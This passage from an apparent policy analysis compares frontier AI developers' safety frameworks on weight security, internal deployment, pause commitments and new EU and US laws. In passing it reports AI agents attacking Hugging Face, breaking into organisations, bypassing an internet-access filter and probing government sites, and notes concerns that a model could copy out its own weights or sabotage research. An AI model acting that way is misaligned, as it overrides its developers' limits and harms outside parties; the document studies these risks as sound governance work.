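Several developers borrow terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), to describe their security. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then defined a security level for defending against each group.

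| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorists and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking units |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operations, with teams that tailor their methods to one target |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 should also be able to stop everyone in the first two groups.

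RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff or sending in armed men. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 are probably infeasible for the three weaker groups of attackers but feasible for states, so a company that moves from level 3 to level 4 has to defend against methods it could previously ignore.

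The experts disagreed more about what states can do than about weaker attackers' abilities, but generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops.

### Promises by the end of 2025

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. In December 2025 it compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published. Eleven covered weight security, while nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Weight security had therefore converged in form among companies with a framework, which trading-up theory doesn't predict for a process practice.

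This count leaves out companies without a framework. Twenty companies had agreed to publish one, either by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul or by joining later. Mistral was one of them, but it still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Neither did Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

The eleven promises also differ a good deal, as the passages that METR quotes show.

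| Company | Promise about weights | Attackers it has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High protection once a model reaches a set danger threshold, with independent testing by expert attackers | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use untargeted methods |
| Google DeepMind | RAND level 2 for models that help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research; level 4 for models that automate it, if the whole field does the same | Those in RAND's levels |
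| OpenAI | Six kinds of practice, including access control and audits, for models with "High" capability | Not specified |
| Meta | Access only for a core research team at high risk, and for a few experts at critical risk | Not specified |
| xAI | Standards that it says are already in place | A motivated attacker without state backing |
| Microsoft | Encryption, restricted access and simulated attacks for high-risk models | Most cybercrime groups and insiders |
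| Amazon | Extra measures past a critical threshold, on top of existing encryption and hardware keys | Not specified |
| G42 (UAE) | Four levels of its own that rise with capability | State-backed thieves at the top level |
| Magic (US) | Stronger controls once tests show dangerous capabilities | Non-state attackers, and eventually states |
| Cohere | General company security, with stricter access to unreleased weights | Insiders and outsiders of unspecified skill |
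| Nvidia | Access for essential staff at first, if a model shows frontier capabilities | Not specified |
| Naver (South Korea) | None | None |

Six of the promises describe the attackers in enough detail for the promises to be placed approximately on RAND's scale. The other five mostly list security measures. OpenAI's list, for example, includes access controls and audits but doesn't specify which attackers, from amateurs to intelligence agencies, the company expects them to stop.

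Companies promise different levels of security for models that pose the same danger. Suppose tests show that a model could significantly help someone with a basic science education make a known biological weapon. Anthropic's framework would call for protection against organised criminals and its own employees, which is roughly RAND level 3, and Microsoft's would require much the same. Google DeepMind's would recommend level 2, and OpenAI's would require its six kinds of practice. xAI would presumably rely on the standards it says it already has. The comparison is rough because the companies word their danger thresholds differently, but wording is unlikely to explain a gap of a whole level between Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

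Each company also decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below all of the company's thresholds for severe risk, so the model didn't trigger any of the security levels in the table. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" in cybersecurity, and Meta judged that Muse Spark, without safeguards, met its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons. These judgments may reflect real differences between the models, but two companies with identical security promises could still protect similar models differently if one judged its model less dangerous.

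A promise in a framework may also not be in force yet. In answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, Google DeepMind described its framework as fully implemented, and Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented. OpenAI said implementation was still in progress, a year after it published the current version. These answers cover the frameworks as a whole, and a company that defines "implemented" strictly may look worse than one that doesn't. Google DeepMind's answer, for example, refers to the safeguards required for the risks the company has detected so far.

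### What changed in 2026

Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic issued new versions of their frameworks in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute says that five companies, including OpenAI and xAI, published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. However, its list of versions dates OpenAI's framework to April 2025 and xAI's to August 2025, so any effect of the 2026 deadlines is visible in only three of the five.

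Google DeepMind kept its system of matching capabilities to RAND security levels, and one of the Institute's reviewers praised it for this. In its new policy, Anthropic promises better records of what happens during AI development. But it presents some stricter controls only as recommendations for the whole industry, including separating systems and staff inside the company and preventing anyone from modifying a model without authorisation.

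Google DeepMind had already taken a similar position, saying that the field as a whole must adopt level 4. A reasonable argument for this is that if several companies have equally capable models, a thief can steal the least protected one, so a company that adopts level 4 alone may not make the public much safer. That company would still pay the full cost, and its researchers would work more slowly than their rivals. Neither company has so far promised to adopt the most demanding security alone, though both may sincerely want a common standard.

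### Cost, secrecy and published weights

RAND thought adequate security would require much more investment than companies seemed likely to make. The frameworks' promises get vaguer as the protection gets more expensive. OpenAI says it expects to update its framework before any model reaches "Critical" capability. Microsoft says protecting critical-risk models needs further work and investment. Meta limits its strictest promise to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

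This pattern fits the cost explanation fairly well. Some of the vagueness may instead have a technical cause. Even RAND's experts disagreed about how to judge attacks by states, and a company can't specify defences that nobody has developed. Comparing what companies spend would be a better test, but the Future of Life Institute says it can't assess investment in protecting weights because companies rarely disclose it.

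Companies have good reason to keep some details of their defences secret, as RAND accepts, because attackers would also read whatever they published. Weight security is a credence good, so buyers can't judge its quality, and even the company may not know how well its defences work. The most advanced intruders usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never learned of the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about.

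Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, however, because it would let every company promise level 5 without anyone finding out whether they had met it. Most promised much less, and Google DeepMind openly recommended level 2 for some dangerous models. Companies seem to expect that somebody, perhaps their own staff, a court or a future regulator, could hold them to their promises. G42 came close to promising the maximum, but only for models at its highest capability threshold, so the promise requires little of it until it builds such a model.

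A company's release strategy may also affect what it promises about weight security. As RAND points out, there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download. In its 2025 framework, Meta says that security for moderate-risk models will depend on how it plans to release them. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all publish the weights of their best models and have no framework. Their lack of weight-security promises is limited evidence that release strategy matters, because a company without a framework has made no framework promises on any subject. Alibaba also has no framework, although it keeps its best models private. Release strategy also can't explain why Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promised different things, since all three keep their best weights private.

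Publishing weights can also move safety work earlier. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained them on biological and cyber tasks to see how dangerous someone else could make them. It did no such training when testing GPT-5.5, and told the Institute that its other tests were appropriate for a model whose weights it does not release. That approach is sensible, but it means that OpenAI's safety case for GPT-5.5 depends on nobody stealing the weights.

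### Why firms protect weights without a rule

A developer has a good commercial reason to protect its model weights, whatever the law says, whereas Scharpf's steelmaker gains nothing from a cleaner furnace. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND puts the cost of running a model of this kind at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief would get the result of that investment and pay almost nothing to use it.

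But this reason only goes so far. A company that considers only its own losses will buy a security measure if

s < d × L

where s is the yearly cost of the measure, d is how much it reduces the yearly chance of theft, and L is what a theft would cost the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost it $200 million. Better access controls cost $4 million a year and reduce the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. They save the company an expected 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million a year, so it buys them.

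Defences against a determined state might cost a company $60 million a year and reduce the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $200 million, the defences save it an expected $20 million, so it doesn't buy them. If the theft would also do $1 billion of harm to other people, the expected saving for everyone is 0.10 × $1.2 billion = $120 million. That is twice what the defences cost, but most of it goes to people who don't pay for them.

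On this account, moderate protection should spread without any rule requiring it, but protection against states should not. The frameworks roughly fit this pattern. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI all aim mainly to stop attackers who lack a state's full backing, and their promises to protect against stronger attackers are vague or conditional. Consistent with trading-up theory, no market with strict rules pushed companies towards stronger security in these years, but the theory leaves out the protection that companies wanted for themselves.

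The frameworks also contain signs of this commercial interest. xAI's policy includes measures against people who use a model's answers in bulk to train a cheaper copy. xAI presents these measures as a way to stop advanced AI from spreading without authorisation, but they also protect it from competitors. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels from weights to ideas about how to build better models, which an employee can give away in a brief conversation. It warns that leaks could erode a technological lead, which companies have a commercial reason to prevent even without a safety policy.

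### Rules for models used inside the company

A model used inside the company can pose an insider risk, since it may write code on the same systems that hold its weights. OpenAI worries that a sufficiently capable model could copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage research. Rules about internal deployment are meant to reduce these risks, as well as the more ordinary risk that staff will misuse the model.

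In April 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The report argued that companies could use their most capable models to automate AI research out of public view, and called for safety frameworks to cover internal use. By June 2026 four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had published a rule covering internal use.

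| Company | Published rule on internal use |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to check them, as part of its response to models that can automate research |
| OpenAI | Put safeguards in place for large-scale internal use once a model rates "High" in cybersecurity |
| Google DeepMind | Consider high-risk internal use when assessing models that reach a set level of stealth and awareness of their situation; add safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
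| Meta | Regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and give the authorities a summary "as appropriate" |
| xAI | No rule, but an intention to publish information about its internal use of AI |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None |

These rules have little in common beyond their subject. Three of them depend on what a model can do, though the relevant abilities differ. Of the models the Institute examined, GPT-5.5 met OpenAI's condition. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had not reached its threshold for automating research, and Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its threshold for this type of risk. Meta's rule has no such condition. It requires the company to assess and report, but specifies little about what the company must do if the assessment goes badly. As the Institute describes them, none of the four rules requires outsiders to test a model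 before staff start using it widely.

A model that is too dangerous to release may still be used inside the company, so it matters whether anyone outside would know. OpenAI told the Institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body if a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said it aims to share relevant information with the authorities if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company hasn't dealt with.

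### What companies told the Institute

The 2026 survey had three questions about broad internal deployment, meaning that many teams can access a model for normal use. They covered whether outside safety tests came before or after this deployment, how much testing the company requires first, and which safeguards it uses. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the survey, though not all answered every question. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, so outsiders lost a source of information about a company with no published rule.

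OpenAI answered that outside tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute's report calls it the only company to disclose the order of the two, but in the survey answers printed in the same document, one other company said the tests had finished before broad internal deployment. The report's claim is therefore too strong, although disclosure was still rare. Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests, so the question didn't apply to it.

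OpenAI's answer is some of the clearest evidence that developers treat product and process differently. Outsiders tested GPT-5.5 before customers received it, but staff were already using it widely before those tests were complete. Because the company, the model and the tests were the same in both cases, the contrast can't be due to differences in size, culture or openness, as a contrast between companies might be.

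It doesn't show why, however. One plausible reason is delay. OpenAI said that the longest any outside tester had continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. If staff had to wait for tests of that length, the company could lose several weeks of use from its best model each time. Another plausible reason is that customers and journalists notice a release but not the day engineers get access. There may also be less need for caution with staff, who are fewer than the public and easier to hold to account. That argument applies more to misuse by people than to a model acting on its own, which is the danger OpenAI emphasises.

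OpenAI gave no general standard in response to the second question, about how much testing it requires. It explained why strong cyber abilities make internal use riskier, and said it was speeding up work on tests, safeguards and procedures. It also pointed to a system that monitors all its standard internal coding agents, which are models that write and run code with some independence. Z.ai said it has formal requirements for internal use that are less strict than those for outside release. They cover cyberattacks, AI research, scheming (a model hiding its real aims) and a model's awareness of its situation.

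Z.ai also gave the most specific answer about safeguards. It said it blocks misuse, logs all staff inputs to its models and all outputs, keeps these logs for at least 30 days and checks all of them for abnormal activity. It also claimed to monitor suspicious outputs in real time. Anthropic described its approach as "nuanced" and "rigorous" and said its safeguards depend on the product, the type of harm and the use, which may well be true but gives outsiders little to check.

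Z.ai's answers are surprising because the company has no published framework and received an F for risk assessment. If the answers are accurate, Z.ai has internal practices that its public documents don't mention, which is another reason not to assume that a company lacks a practice because it hasn't published one. The Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so the survey wouldn't detect inaccurate answers.

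### What prompted the new rules

Anthropic and Meta added their new rules on internal deployment in framework versions published in 2026, after California's SB 53, which covers internal use, had taken effect. The timing supports the legal explanation, as does Meta's promise to send summaries to the authorities. Google DeepMind's case is less clear. The Institute says the company's updated framework added internal deployment, but lists this alongside manipulation, which the 2025 version already covered, so some of the change may predate the update.

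OpenAI's rule dates from April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, so it can't have been a response to the final law. OpenAI attributed its later work on internal safeguards to the growing cyber abilities of its models, so by its own account it was preparing for a danger it expected. When it tested GPT-5.5, it found the model slightly more misaligned than earlier ones, meaning more likely to act against its developer's intentions, but found no evidence of severe problems.

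An incident did not necessarily lead a company to publish a rule. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Alibaba with properly handling a case in which an AI system had acted without permission, but as of June 2026 the company still had no public plan for monitoring and controlling models in internal use. Alibaba may have changed its private procedures, but other developers can't learn from unpublished procedures, and outsiders can't check whether the company still follows them.

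## Pause commitments traced through successive policy versions

Of the three process practices, a pause commitment is the easiest to follow over time, because companies publish the wording and anyone can compare versions. The comparison has to include the conditions attached to the promise, because a company can keep a promise to stop while raising the danger threshold that triggers it or relaxing the safeguards that would make a pause unnecessary.

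### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels. It placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it scored 50 per cent on a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Each level required Anthropic to have certain security measures in place before training such a model and certain safeguards before releasing one. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the requirements for them.

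Anthropic measured danger against what people could do without advanced AI, so it might move a model down a level if, for example, defences against biological attacks improved. In a footnote, it ruled out doing so on the grounds that other companies' models were equally dangerous, since that could lead to a "race to the bottom".

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), retained the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. However, Anthropic now said in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

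The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the conditions for a pause also changed. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the self-replication threshold into a checkpoint, so reaching it would lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. The same update added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, so not every trigger loosened. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

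On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop. This made the standard easier to meet in the same month that the company first activated the level 3 safeguards and had to meet it. Anthropic argued, and may well be right, that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk, because a widely shared method of defeating the safeguards was a likelier route to mass misuse.

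Under the version in force at the end of 2025, if a model needed level 3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, had to approve these measures. If the measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the security standard was in place, but missing safeguards against misuse would not stop training if security was adequate. Anthropic expected to rarely need the stronger restrictions.

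### The other three companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 graded models from low to critical risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue to develop it only if the risk was high or lower. The April 2025 version has just two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard, according to the text METR reproduces. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can accept any remaining risk.

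The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

Google DeepMind's promise was weaker from the start. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 said that if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, the company would either pause development or deployment or adopt additional protocols. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the passages METR quotes on halting contain no direct promise to stop. They give examples of when the risk of going further is acceptable, such as when the model's security matches that of other models with similar capabilities. The other models could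 be Google's own, but if they include rivals' models, weak security at other companies could justify weak security at Google.

Meta's 2025 framework plainly required the company to stop development, but only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could end in catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. At a lower threshold, Meta would withhold the model from release. The word "uniquely" implicitly makes the commitment to stop depend on competitors, because Meta's model arguably wouldn't meet the condition if a rival's model already enabled the same attack.

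Some other companies had simpler clauses. Microsoft said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it couldn't sufficiently reduce. xAI set numerical limits for deployment, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. How often a model refuses such questions is much easier to measure than whether it could help cause a catastrophe, but it is a different measure, and exceeding the limit doesn't stop training.

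| Company and version in force at the end of 2025 | Trigger | What would stop | Who decides | Role of competitors | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Model needs level 3 safeguards that aren't ready | Release; training too if security is missing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without them | 24 February: promises delay only in two situations that depend on competitors. 2 April: says it may also pause in others |
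| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability without the required safeguards | Release at High; development at Critical | Chief executive or delegate | May lower requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | No new version by June |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Model reaches a set capability level and the remaining risk is unacceptable | Development or release, by implication | An unnamed "governance function" | Security may match that of similar models | April: new version; the Future of Life Institute wants it to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing |
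| Meta, February 2025 | Model uniquely enables a catastrophic attack and Meta can't reduce the risk | Development; release alone at a lower threshold | Senior managers | Built into "uniquely" | April: new version; the Institute counts Meta among the companies that retreated |

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI call the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* its most significant update yet. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

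The promises to delay now apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. Suppose Anthropic has built one or is about to. Whether it has promised to wait depends on its rivals:

- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends if it loses its lead.
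- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
- If at least one competitor has such a model and can't make the argument, Anthropic has not promised to delay.

In the last case, developers are racing and some are careless. A promise to stop would matter most then, but stopping alone would also hurt Anthropic the most.

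The rewrite also changed what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, so uncertainty favoured stronger safeguards or a pause. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about competitors, so it is free to continue when that evidence is uncertain.

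Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, but other parts of the policy became stricter and require it to explain more about why it is continuing. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the report justifies going ahead largely by citing the risk other developers already create, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve it. Previously, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide to proceed and only had to inform the board and the Trust.

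Anthropic made the April update in response to readers who had found the wording unclear. It stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and that this had also been true in February. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic went slightly further and said it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the promises don't cover. METR's *Published company policies* still listed that version as the latest on 19 November 2026.

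### The finding that four companies retreated

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

The finding is best supported for Anthropic, whose texts show the change directly. The Institute also asks Google DeepMind to reverse its backsliding, but its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta don't mention pausing. OpenAI's retreat must largely predate 2026, because its framework still dated from April 2025. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern.

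People also disagree about what Anthropic had originally promised. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant accepted that people could easily have understood the old policy as a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Another replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that it was such a promise. Anthropic's own early description of the policy, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, supports the second view. In it, the company called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

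Anthropic gave competition as one reason for the change. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. OpenAI's clause rests on a similar idea, that a rival's unsafe release limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the risk.

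How good this argument is depends on the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers have equally capable models, and that each model has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%.

Suppose each of four developers has an independent 2% chance of building a model that causes a catastrophe by acting on its own. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%. If one developer stops, the risk falls by about a quarter, to 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%, even though its rivals carry on. But if the danger is a terrorist group that can use any of the four models, one developer's pause removes almost none of the risk. The case against pausing alone is therefore stronger for misuse than for models that act on their own. Anthropic adds that a developer that stopped would lose its ability to do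 safety research, while those with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument applies to both dangers but is harder to check.

### Convergence downward

At the end of 2025, pause commitments could fairly be called uneven, since only some frameworks set conditions for halting development and several companies had no framework. In 2026 Anthropic, which had made one of the most detailed promises, moved towards the companies that had promised nothing. According to the Institute, the other three large American developers had moved in the same direction. These changes are better described as convergence towards weaker commitments than as continued unevenness, although the companies' remaining promises still differ.

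The retreat on pausing weakened a process practice, which trading-up theory allows for but Holzinger and Sommerer seldom found in environmental policy. The case also helps separate the effect of cost from that of visibility, because Anthropic withdrew its promise publicly. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. This fits the prediction that cost would weaken such a promise as the conditions for a pause came closer to being met, though it is only one case.

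### Was it a race to the bottom?

Companies that loosen their promises in the same period are not necessarily in a race to the bottom, in which one company's weaker promise gives the next a reason to weaken its own.

The order of events is compatible with this. Anthropic added its clause about rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI added one in April 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta released new versions of theirs two months later. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi raises this worry, asking why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

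But the companies cited rivals' speed and safeguards as their reasons, and none cited another company's decision to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others advance without strong protection, "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to competition it expected. The approaching legal deadlines may also explain the timing of the April updates.

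Anthropic (2026) gave other causes in the post announcing the rewrite. Its danger thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also blamed a political climate opposed to regulation. It added that some safeguards might be impossible for a single company, citing RAND's judgment that security against a state's top-priority operations is "currently not possible".

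The measurement problem seems real, as Anthropic has had to revise its AI research threshold twice since February. In April it clarified that doubling the pace of progress meant the progress of AI systems, not researchers' productivity. If the most advanced models would normally gain a factor of 9 in a year from more computing power and better methods combined, double the pace means a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if other factors slowed research as much as AI tools sped it up. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

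Ambiguity alone doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up the promise, however. In 2025 it responded to an unclear result by applying the level 3 safeguards as a precaution, which was a manageable burden. At higher levels, the same precaution might have meant a long pause. Unclear thresholds became a reason to change the policy because caution had become more burdensome, and competition accounts for much of that burden. Competitive pressure therefore probably contributed, but there is little evidence that one company's retreat caused another's.

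### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) meant for deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests, and the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

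Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required its pause. Its promises to delay depend on how capable its models are and where its rivals stand, and none mentions incidents. The pause fits better with the freedom to stop that Anthropic had stated in April.

OpenAI's case is closer. Its clauses also depend on capability, so the attack on Hugging Face alone would not have triggered them. But on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The 2025 framework calls for a halt at that threshold until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. If the clause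 had any effect, it was a partial pause of a few weeks.

In late September, OpenAI said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed a filter on its internet access (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Within days, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

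These pauses count against the view that competition makes it impossible to stop alone, since both companies stopped without an agreement that their rivals would do the same. But they stopped after losing control of their own systems, when continuing could have exposed them to more break-ins, lawsuits and government action. A company that paused at a capability threshold would give up progress before anything had gone wrong, and mostly for other people's benefit. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had all supported the option of slowing or pausing in that situation. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would do so only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

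## What changed when laws reached development practices

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Both cover work that developers do before customers see a model, so comparing company documents from before and after those dates gives some evidence of whether process practices change once a law covers them. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the laws, because models also became more capable and competition increased over the same period. But if the laws changed practices, the changes should match the legal duties and appear at the companies subject to them.

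### What the texts require

The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security duties only for providers of the most advanced models.

The American texts are AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties below fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois entries follow the version the state Senate passed, so the signed act may differ in some details.

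| Subject | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Weight security | Measures that meet a stated security goal | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights | Describe this in detail | As in California |
| Internal use | Assess risks throughout development and use | Describe how the company manages the risks; send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months | As in California, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Much as in New York |
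| Safety framework | Keep it "state-of-the-art"; give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Reports on models | Report risk measures to the AI Office | Publish a report by the day of release, with summaries of tests for catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California, with the summaries in machine-readable form |

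The state laws mostly require a company to describe its practices and then follow its own description. SB 53 sets no minimum level of security for model weights, so a company that promises to stop only amateur hackers would meet the requirement to address the subject, as would one that promises to stop intelligence agencies. A company must report a theft of weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury. None of the three laws requires outside tests to finish before staff start using a model widely, so OpenAI could again let staff do so before the tests finish, as it did with GPT-5.5.

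The EU code is more demanding. A signatory's framework must set tiers of risk, explain which protections each tier requires and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. The company must also review the framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the security measures include protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders, and a company must reduce unacceptable risks to an acceptable level before it goes further.

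That last duty is close to a pause commitment. But each company proposes and justifies its own test of what is acceptable, so if two signatories faced the same danger, only one might have to stop.

### Who signed the EU code

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), in a version from September 2026, lists 21 full signatories. Those five companies are still on the list, which also includes Anthropic.

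xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which it announced on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign at all. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list.

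In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that companies that signed the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that refused, including Meta, still had to comply with the Act but would have to prove their compliance another way.

Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to what it publishes. Meta refused to sign the code but issued a fuller safety framework in April 2026, while Mistral signed the whole code and had published no framework by June. Mistral may not have broken its promise, because the code requires a framework only for the most advanced models, and the company must show it to the AI Office, not necessarily to the public.

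### Company documents before and after

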